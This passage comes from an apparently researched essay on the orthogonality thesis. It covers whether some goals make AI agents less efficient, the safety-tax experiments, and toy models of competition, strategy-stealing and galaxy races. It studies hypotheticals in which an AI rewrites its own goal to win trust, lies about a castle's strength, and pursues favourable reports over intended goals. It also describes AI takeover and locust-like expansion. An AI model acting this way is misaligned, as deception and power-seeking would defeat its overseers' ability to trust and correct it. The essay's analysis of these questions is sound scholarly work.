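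Geraschenko used circular preferences to argue that the space of possible minds can be vast and still have rules. There are infinitely many whole numbers, but none has two different prime factorizations, and he thought there might be similar theorems about minds. Yudkowsky replied that the later arguments for the thesis, such as the one about Gandhi, don't support circular preferences, and that everything he wanted to conclude from the thesis still follows if we leave circular preferences out.

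It is reasonable to leave circular preferences out of the 95% test. No utility function can represent them, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. We therefore have no scale on which to measure the success of an agent that has them. The goal of making paperclips doesn't have this problem. But Geraschenko's broader point still holds, because nobody has proved that circularity is the only restriction.

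### The price of being able to change goals

*Orthogonality is expensive*, by the AI researcher Beren Millidge, is about agents that can switch between arbitrary goals while they operate. Such an agent has to store extra information and plan each action from scratch by simulating and scoring the consequences. A specialized agent can do much of this work during training and store the results as habits. It then needs little computation to act, but its habits may be useless if its goal changes.

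Commenters replied that the thesis is about whether we can design an agent for any goal, and Millidge agreed to move this distinction from a footnote into the main text. For the 95% test, his argument even favours the paperclip maximizer, because an agent that will only ever want paperclips can specialize as much as its rivals do. An agent would be at a disadvantage if its designers needed to be able to correct its goal later, because it would have to stay flexible, but this would be true whatever its goal was.

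An agent may also be able to rely on habit more for some goals than for others. Making identical paperclips involves the same few problems over and over, while curing rare diseases involves many different ones. But the strong form of the thesis allows for this difference, because a person paid to cure rare diseases would face the same variety of problems.

### When better theories change what a goal means

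Taylor rejects both the strong form of the orthogonality thesis and the opposite view, that all sufficiently intelligent agents end up with the same goal. In *The Obliqueness Thesis* she argues that agents don't divide neatly into fixed values and improving beliefs, and that thinking changes some of what we would call their values.

One of Taylor's arguments concerns the concepts a goal uses. She thinks paperclips are a natural concept for minds of roughly human intelligence and become less natural for more intelligent ones. An agent might start by defining a paperclip as a piece of bent wire that holds paper together. When it learns modern physics, it has to decide which arrangements of quantum fields count as paperclips. Geraschenko asked whether the agent might loosen the definition once it learned that static electricity can also hold paper together. Nobody has found a satisfactory general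 method for translating a goal from an old theory into a new one.

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* suggests that a paperclip maximizer may lose to rivals that seek power, because it has to keep spending effort translating between its best physical theory and a rough human concept, and they don't. But an agent that wants power or intelligence also has to decide which arrangements of quantum fields count as power or intelligence, and those concepts seem no easier to translate. The translation may also take little effort once the agent has done it, just as an engineer who understands quantum mechanics can still order steel by the tonne.

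The essay doesn't estimate how much less efficient some goals would make an agent, but it lists observations that would count against its view. One would be that increasingly capable models keep the exact goals they were trained on, even when their understanding of the world changes greatly. Another would be that, in complex environments, agents with narrow goals regularly beat agents that optimize for intelligence.

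Taylor also points out that an agent is simpler to describe if its values reuse concepts it already needs for thinking. For example, a mind that relies on abstract algebra needs little extra code to value algebraic patterns. This gives some goals an advantage, but the disadvantage for other goals is probably like agent A's in the table, since a large mind has to store the extra description only once.

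Most of Taylor's other arguments are about which values intelligent agents tend to have. She notes, for example, that people who think hard about ethics often change their minds. Such tendencies matter for forecasting, but they don't show that an agent with an unusual goal would think less efficiently. A commenter replied that the weak form of the thesis survives her arguments. Taylor guessed that intelligence and values are about 3 degrees apart, where 90 degrees would be full independence, and the commenter guessed 60. She acknowledged that the question they were answering was unclear.

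### When other agents can see the goal

An agent can also do badly because others dislike its goal. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue that an AI might therefore rewrite its own goal. Suppose a paperclip maximizer promises to reward Alice if she helps it. Once she has helped, rewarding her would only leave it with fewer paperclips, so she expects it to break the promise and refuses to help. If it visibly changes its goal so that it hates breaking promises, she will help, and it may end up with more paperclips than if it had kept its original goal.

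A paperclip maximizer could even publicly adopt a strong aversion to green paperclips. Enemies who wanted to hurt it would then make green paperclips, which would serve its original goal.

These changes can help or hurt the agent. Suppose an AI has to defend a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. Attackers leave a strong castle alone and destroy a weak one, and if they can't tell which it is, they only raid the fields. The AI loses 10 if the castle is destroyed and 2 if the fields are raided. An AI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever it is, so its silence reveals a weak one, and it loses 5 on average. If the attackers know that the AI might lie, they can't rely on what it says, so they always raid the fields and it loses only 2.

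Miller and colleagues conclude that whether the thesis holds depends on the agent's environment. They call the thesis "strong" if it holds in every environment; Arbital uses the word differently. They accept the full thesis for an agent far more powerful than everyone around it. They expect an agent with a few powerful neighbours to modify its goal somewhat, in ways that depend on its intelligence. If many equal agents are struggling to survive, Miller and colleagues expect each one to give up almost all of its original goal.

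In these examples, the paperclip maximizer reasons well but gets worse results because others react to its goal, so its cognitive efficiency need not be lower. If we counted other agents' trust as a resource and stipulated that both agents start with the same amount, the difference would disappear from the 95% test. But the difference would still matter to anyone trying to predict which agents will succeed.

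An agent may also gain trust in other ways. Miller and colleagues discuss reputation, though they think it would often be too weak. Häggström mentions functional decision theory, a controversial account of rational choice under which an agent might resist blackmail without changing its goal.

### Values as filters

Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that no real intelligence can separate its goals from its thinking. When an animal tastes something bitter and spits it out, the taste is both a judgment that the food is bad and a prediction that it may be poisonous. Evolution gave animals many such reactions, which direct their attention to the few things that matter and let them ignore the rest.

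Heylighen says an agent without filters like these would have far too much to consider. A chess player with 30 possible moves on each of 60 turns faces about 4 × 10^88 possible games. An AI that writes a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words has 10^2000 possible answers. He argues that language models can handle so many options because they learn human values along with human knowledge, so they generate sensible and decent answers first. He thinks an AI made to judge everything by one utility function would lose these filters and become less intelligent.

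Chess programs are a counterexample to part of this. They have a single fixed goal and can't examine 10^88 games, yet they play far better than any human by using filters to pick out moves that look promising for winning. A paperclip maximizer would need filters too, but they could pick out what matters to making paperclips. Heylighen would reply that rules that work in chess don't carry over to the open world, where anything might turn out to be relevant. That is true, but it shows only that good filters are hard to get, which is a problem for an agent with any goal.

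His argument does suggest one disadvantage of having purposes very different from ours. Human writing is full of judgments about what matters to humans, so an AI trained on it learns filters for human purposes with almost no extra training. An AI with very different purposes might have to learn more filters of its own, which would take more training but wouldn't necessarily make it less efficient afterwards.

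### Hubinger's test

Several of these disputes would be easier to settle with measurements. Hubinger designed his version of optimization power for a test that works as follows:

1. Choose a set of goals that we might want an AI to pursue.
2. Use the same training method to produce one system for each goal.
3. Measure each system's optimization power, in bits, by its own goal.
4. Calculate the standard deviation of the results. If it is small, the method works about equally well for all the goals.

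Measuring in bits allows us to include both easy and difficult goals, although we would also need Kosoy's correction for the length of the goal's description. Here are invented results for two training methods:

| Goal | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Company profit | 24 bits | 30 bits |
| Paperclips made | 25 bits | 30 bits |
| A family's safety | 23 bits | 18 bits |
| A good state of the world | 24 bits | 18 bits |
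| Standard deviation | 0.7 bits | 6 bits |

Both methods average 24 bits, but Method 2 is much better at goals that are easy to measure. Hubinger feared that real training methods resemble Method 2, because they rely on feedback, and accurate feedback is easier to give about profit than about the state of the world.

He imagined an AI that sincerely tries to do whatever Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, asks. Pichai wants Google to make money, but he also wants his family to be safe and the world to be in a good state. If the AI is much better at making money than at serving his other goals, Pichai might give it a lot of power to make money without realizing that those other goals will suffer. Competition from companies with similar AIs might also leave him little choice.

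The standard deviation can be small even when one result is very bad. If 99 systems score 20 bits and one scores 10, the standard deviation is about 1 bit, the same as if half scored 19 and half scored 21. The orthogonality thesis applies to almost any goal, so we should look at the lowest score as well.

A large standard deviation wouldn't refute the thesis either. If we can't measure the state of the world accurately, training may produce a system that pursues something else, such as favourable reports. That system could be extremely good at getting them and still score badly on the goal we intended. The test shows which goals a training method can produce capable agents for, while the thesis is about which agents are possible.

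### Experiments that vary the goal

The following experiments from 2025 and 2026 show what happens to a model's work when researchers change what the work is for, or train the model to refuse harmful requests. They don't test the orthogonality thesis directly, because none of them gives otherwise identical agents different final goals and measures how well each agent achieves its own.

Zhou and Ackerman came closest to changing only the goal, by varying the prize that a model's writing could win. Across 8,400 pairs of texts, models didn't write reliably better or worse for prizes they ranked high than for prizes they ranked low. Writing equally well for such different outcomes would be mild evidence for the thesis, but only if the prizes worked as goals. The simpler explanation is that the prizes didn't motivate the models at all.

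Other changes to the prompt did affect the quality of the work. When the researchers told a model it was "world-class" instead of "skilled", judges preferred its work 61% of the time. Harmful prizes made the work worse, especially for grant proposals, which won only 30% of comparisons. This decline looks more like reluctance than a loss of ability.

A model's goal seems to affect its effort more than the quality of its work. *Value Leakage* (2026) measured how persistently models tried to send money to various recipients with a tool that always returned an error. Every model tried harder for some recipients than for others, and persistence correlated with how much the models said they liked the recipient. Nahum and colleagues found that threatening a model with the loss of money made it write more tokens, but that encouragement and pressure affected effort more than the quality of the result.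 A model that writes more without doing better is less efficient, although its ability hasn't changed.

Safety training has produced much larger differences. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. They trained it further on 1,000 examples of how to respond to harmful requests, using either SafeChain, a dataset with long chains of reasoning, or DirectRefusal, a dataset with a short, fixed thought followed by a refusal. They then measured the model's average accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and how often it gave harmful answers to 1,000 harmful questions.

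| Model | Reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After further training on SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After further training on DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

After SafeChain, the model was 89% as accurate as before, and after DirectRefusal only 51%. If we measured efficiency by accuracy, both versions would fail the 95% test. Reasoning training made the model much more capable but also much more willing to give harmful answers (first two rows). This is a problem for Heylighen because, at least in this model, ability and decent values did not improve together.

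The loss depended heavily on which model and dataset the researchers combined, so it doesn't show that caring about safety makes a model less intelligent. DeepSeek32B lost only about 1 percentage point on the science test after training on SafeChain, possibly because a closely related model had written the SafeChain examples. LIMO32B lost 8 points after the same training and became no safer, so its loss must have come from the training itself.

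Later work supports this explanation. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) rewrote safety examples to resemble what the model would have written. Compared with ordinary training, this improved average reasoning accuracy by 30.2% with DirectRefusal and by 21.2% with another dataset. The less the examples resembled the model's own writing, the more reasoning ability the model lost. If better examples can remove much of the loss while keeping the model as safe, most of the loss did not come from the goal.

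*SAVeR²* (2026), which proposes another way to avoid the loss, defines it as a change in reasoning performance:

Δ = J(θ) − J(θ₀),

where J is the model's reasoning performance, θ₀ stands for the model before safety training and θ for the model afterwards. If Δ is negative, its size is the safety tax. This is a useful definition for developers, who want to know what they lose in practice. But it attributes the whole drop to safety training, even if training on 1,000 poorly matched cooking recipes would have done as much damage.

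To separate the two, researchers could train one copy of a model to refuse harmful requests and another to pursue an unrelated goal, using examples of the same length and style. If both copies lost the same amount of capability, the goal would not be responsible. To test the thesis directly, they would have to give many copies different goals to pursue over long tasks, check that each copy really had its goal, and give each one an incentive to do the others' work.

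## What a small efficiency gap costs in competition

If experiments showed that a certain goal makes an agent 5% less efficient, the agent would still pass the 95% test but might lose to its rivals. Yudkowsky raised this issue in the exchange on Arbital. He asked whether Christiano agreed that an agent with human values, 95% cognitive efficiency and equally advanced technology should be at no disadvantage in colonizing other galaxies or in taking over the world during an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI rapidly improves itself). His statement allowed for a slight disadvantage if AI developed slowly.

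Christiano explained his verdict on such a gap, "regrettable but far from catastrophic", with a toy model.

### A race between two projects

In the model, two projects compete and the more productive one takes over the world. Productivity depends heavily on luck. Its logarithm follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of 2, so about two thirds of projects have between half and twice the typical productivity. One of the two projects has a handicap of 5%. Christiano gave its chance of coming out ahead as maybe 48%, and we can reconstruct the calculation:

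1. In natural logarithms, the handicap is ln 0.95 = −0.051 and the factor of 2 is ln 2 = 0.693.
2. Both projects vary independently, so the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.693 × √2 = 0.980.
3. The handicap is therefore 0.051/0.980 = 0.052 standard deviations, and the weaker project wins with a probability of 47.9%.

The handicap matters more when luck plays a smaller role. With a spread of a factor of 1.1 instead of 2, the weaker project's chance of winning is 35%. The handicap also matters more with more competitors, as Christiano noted. Among ten projects, the handicapped one wins 8.9% of the time instead of 10%, losing about a ninth of its chances. But if the side with good values would almost certainly win anyway, a small handicap barely reduces its chances. Combining the model with his other views, Christiano guessed that the loss might be tenths of a percent, and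 he hoped that even a tiny amount of coordination between the competitors would avoid it.

He considered a single race the best case for an inefficient project, because luck tends to average out over time. To illustrate this, suppose the winner is the project with the higher average log productivity over many independent stages:

| Stages | Weaker project's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 48% |
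| 10 | 43% |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 5% |

In the same model, mistaking 0.0001% effectiveness for 10%, the error Christiano warns about, matters more than a 5% gap. A project that is 10% as effective as its rival has about a 1 in 100 chance of winning a single race, while one that is 0.0001% as effective has a chance of about 10^−45.

### A gap that compounds

The stages in this illustration don't build on one another. But if an agent reinvests what it produces, being less efficient may make it grow more slowly, and then the gap widens, as it did for technology without a ceiling. Ignoring luck, the next table shows the weaker agent's size relative to its rival's after a one-off loss of 5% and with a growth rate that is 5% lower.

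| Times the rival has doubled | One-off loss | Lower growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 71% |
| 20 | 95% | 50% |
| 100 | 95% | 3% |
| 200 | 95% | 0.1% |

A slightly inefficient agent falls further behind with each doubling, however long each one takes. If the race ends after three or four doublings, the agent will be almost level with its rival. Growth also has a limit. An agent that started with one kilogram would use all the ordinary matter in the observable universe, roughly 10^53 kilograms, after only about 176 doublings. Long before that, the speed of light would prevent it from doubling at a steady rate.

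These figures help explain Christiano's stricter condition, asymptotic equivalence. Suppose the growth gap starts at 5% but halves each time the rival doubles. The weaker agent then loses a tenth of a doubling in total and settles at 93% of its rival's size. If the gap instead stays at 5%, the agent passes the 95% test at every stage, but its share of the total shrinks towards zero.

### Copying a rival's strategy

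Even a small group could protect itself against a rival that plans better by copying what the rival does. In *The strategy-stealing assumption*, Christiano (2019) assumed that for any strategy an AI with the wrong goals could use to influence the long-run future, a human group of similar size has an analogous strategy that wins it a similar amount of "flexible influence". Flexible influence is influence, such as money or computing power, that is useful for many different goals.

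The mathematics comes from Jessica Taylor's post *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, the players' shares of a prize always add up to 1. The game is symmetric if each player's share depends on what everyone does, not on who does it, so two players who swap actions also swap shares. Taylor proved that if a coalition in such a game has at least (k − 1)/k of the players, for a whole number k above 1, and knows how the others will play, it can expect at least (k − 1)/k of the prize.

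For example, suppose 80 of 100 players form one coalition and the other 20 form a rival. The proof goes as follows:

1. The large coalition divides itself into four groups of 20.
2. Each group independently chooses its actions in the same way as the rival.
3. By symmetry, all five groups have the same expected share.
4. The rival therefore expects 20% and the large coalition 80%.

The coalition doesn't need to understand why the rival's strategy works. The result also holds in any environment, because any fact that helps the rival's strategy helps the copies equally.

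The symmetry condition requires equal efficiency. If the four groups get 5% less out of every action because of their goal, they can copy the rival perfectly and still do worse. How much worse depends on how the game converts output into shares. If shares are proportional to output, the coalition gets 3.8/4.8 of the prize, or 79.2%, slightly less than the 80% it would get with equal efficiency. If the whole prize goes to the most productive group and luck plays no part, the coalition gets nothing.

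Even with perfect symmetry, the guarantee is limited. Taylor also showed that a coalition with less than half the players can't count on any particular share, because some games let the majority take nearly everything. A commenter observed that a majority can't always count on its proportional share either. Suppose each of five players picks red or blue, and those who picked the less popular colour split the prize (if all five agree, they split it evenly). A team of two can always pick one of each, which limits the other three, who are 60% of the players, to at most half the prize. They get half if they split two to one, and nothing if they all pick the same colour.

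Real strategies are also hard to copy. Taylor pointed out that the best way to gather resources depends on where an agent is and what it has, so copying a rival's strategy means adapting it to a different situation. In the comments on Christiano's post, the researcher Wei Dai added that people can't copy a strategy too subtle for them to understand, and that an AI that defers to its users will repeat their mistakes. Christiano himself worried that people might hand their resources to a badly designed AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time. He said he had meant the assumption as a premise for other arguments, but Dai thought it was better understood as something researchers should try to make true.

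### When equally efficient agents fare differently

Dai later attacked another premise, that the shares always add up to 1. In *Trying to distill why strategy-stealing doesn't work even for consequentialists*, he describes a game in which at most one of two players can win:

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

A moves first. It can surrender, pass, or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of making both players lose. If A passes, B has the same choices, and B's button gives B the 60% chance of winning. If both pass, each has an even chance of winning.

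B would press the button, because 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 is more than the 1.5 it expects from passing. Knowing this, A expects 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 from passing and 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 from pressing the button itself. Surrendering gives it 2, so it surrenders, although its moves are as good as B's. A loses because it would rather see B win than see everything destroyed, while B doesn't care about A's success. A can copy B's actions, but it would have to adopt B's values to be as willing to take the risk.

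The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied that the situation would be mostly unit-sum if people had solved the problem of giving AI the right goals and cared mainly about long-run resources. Dai disagreed, and offered a second model. Two players each own half of one galaxy and compete for another. Each can burn some of what it owns to win a larger share of the second galaxy, and the shares are proportional to the amounts burned. If A burns a and B burns b, A ends up with

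(0.5 − a) + a / (a + b).

When each player chooses its best response to the other, each burns 0.25 galaxies, or half of what it owns. They split the second galaxy evenly and end up with 0.75 galaxies each, when they could have had 1 each by agreeing not to race.

We can use this model to compare the losses from inefficiency with the losses from competition. In the third row below, each unit that A burns counts for only 0.95. In the last row, B burns everything it has, whatever A does. These two rows extend Dai's model.

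| Situation | A burns | A's share of the second galaxy | A's final holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both agree not to race | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Race between equals | 0.25 | 50% | 0.75 |
| A is 5% less effective | 0.25 | 48.7% | 0.74 |
| B burns everything | 0.21 | 29% | 0.59 |

A loses about 0.01 galaxies because of its 5% handicap. It loses 0.25 because of the race itself, and a further 0.16 if its rival wants no resources for later. In this model, then, the rival's goals matter far more than a small difference in efficiency.

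### Values that seek only growth

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discussed rivals of this last kind in a July 2025 talk, "Can Goodness Compete?". He separates two problems that people often confuse. The first is wasteful competition, such as an arms race. Because it leaves everyone worse off, everyone has a reason to end it, so Carlsmith is fairly optimistic that advanced agents could coordinate. The second is that some values may make the agents who hold them better at winning.

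He finds it plausible that a utilitarian could match a paperclip maximizer, because they can do the same things until the end, when one makes paperclips and the other makes happy minds. His harder case is an agent with "locust-like" values, which wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Such an agent might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. A paperclip maximizer wouldn't want to, since it could make paperclips from that galaxy instead. It also can't persuade the locust to stop, because the locust wants to burn galaxies.

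Carlsmith lists other possible advantages. A ruthless agent can lie when a scrupulous one won't, and an agent that never stops to reflect may move first. Neither advantage requires better thinking, so one agent could outcompete another that has the same cognitive efficiency.

In 2012, Carl Shulman argued that locusts would have almost no advantage in space over a civilization that wants to fill the universe with happy lives. This civilization could spread first and start creating those lives only after it reached the most distant accessible galaxies. Its self-copying probes would have to carry instructions for what to do afterwards, but they need enormous stores of technical data anyway, so the instructions might add only a billionth to that data. Because a probe also carries engines, fuel and machinery, the instructions might slow it down by only a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years,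 it would be a hundredth of a light-year behind the locusts.

Whether such a lag matters depends on how far apart the civilizations started. Suppose they started 10 light-years apart, whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and space is not expanding. If the slower civilization is L light-years behind, it gets a fraction (1 − L/10)/2 of the distant galaxies, or none if L is more than 10.

| Speed penalty | Lag after 10 billion light-years | Share of galaxies at that distance |
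|---|---|---|
| One trillionth | 0.01 light-years | 49.95% |
| One two-billionth | 5 light-years | 25% |
| One billionth | 10 light-years | 0% |
| 1% | 100 million light-years | 0% |

Shulman's conclusion therefore still holds if the penalty is a trillionth, but between near neighbours a penalty of a billionth would be enough for the slower civilization to lose the most distant galaxies. If the civilizations had started a billion light-years apart, the slower one would still get about 45% of those galaxies even with the 1% penalty.

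### Growth, defence and finite resources

Shulman and Carlsmith reach different conclusions partly because they assume different things about how much speed an agent can gain by burning resources. Greenblatt suspects that a tiny fraction of a civilization's resources would be enough to send out an absurd number of probes at almost the maximum speed, so burning the rest would gain little. Physics gives some support to this, since raising a probe from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light takes about 3.5 times the energy and makes it only 0.9% faster. Dai answers that a civilization could spend the extra energy on more ships instead of faster ones. Shulman expects the happier civilization to burn resources too as long as doing so gains it new galaxies, and to stop as unclaimed galaxies run out.

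Their disagreement also depends on whether resources are finite. If the supply of unclaimed galaxies were endless, any speed penalty would eventually be decisive, as Shulman acknowledged. But because the universe is expanding, galaxies more than some billions of light-years away recede too fast for anyone to reach. The competition for galaxies therefore ends before a small enough penalty can matter.

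Shulman's strategy of waiting also requires that an agent can hold what it has claimed. Distance helps the defender by giving it warning of an attack. A projectile launched at 90% of the speed of light from the Andromeda galaxy, about 2.5 million light-years away, would arrive some 280,000 years after the light from its launch. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk put the chance that defence has the advantage at perhaps 80%, and so guessed that leaving locusts entirely unchecked would lose about 20% of the future's value. But the commenter also mentioned vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state. If an agent with few resources could trigger it, that agent could destroy everybody's galaxies, however well defended.

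Carlsmith concludes that the best futures probably require limits on competition, at least to stop locust-like agents from arising or growing powerful. He finds this frightening, because whoever enforces the limits could become a tyrant or prevent any further progress. He also concedes that his argument is a little unfair to good values, since he can search all possible value systems for one that beats them. The 95% test allows the same kind of search, so an agent can fail it because of a competitor that nobody ever builds and that therefore never takes any of its resources.

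Even an actual rival with an advantage may not take everything. Beren Millidge argues in *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026) that fierce competition in nature has produced great variety instead of one supreme organism. Plankton compete intensely in a fairly uniform ocean, yet many kinds survive. When one species does very well, others evolve to exploit its weaknesses. For similar reasons, Millidge expects many competing AIs to develop something like human cooperation, provided that they have roughly equal power, remember how others behaved and can gain from trade. This gives more reason to expect that values that help agents cooperate will survive than that arbitrary ones will. He notes that an AI obsessed with paperclips and one obsessed with staplers would have less to trade than two humans do.

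Millidge also observes that an agent can be more powerful than any one rival but much less powerful than all of them combined. An agent that is 5% stronger than each of ten rivals has only about a tenth of their combined strength, so they can stop it if they act together. But if the 5% is an advantage in growth rate, they have limited time to do so. Starting from equal sizes, the leader would outgrow all ten combined after about 66 doublings.
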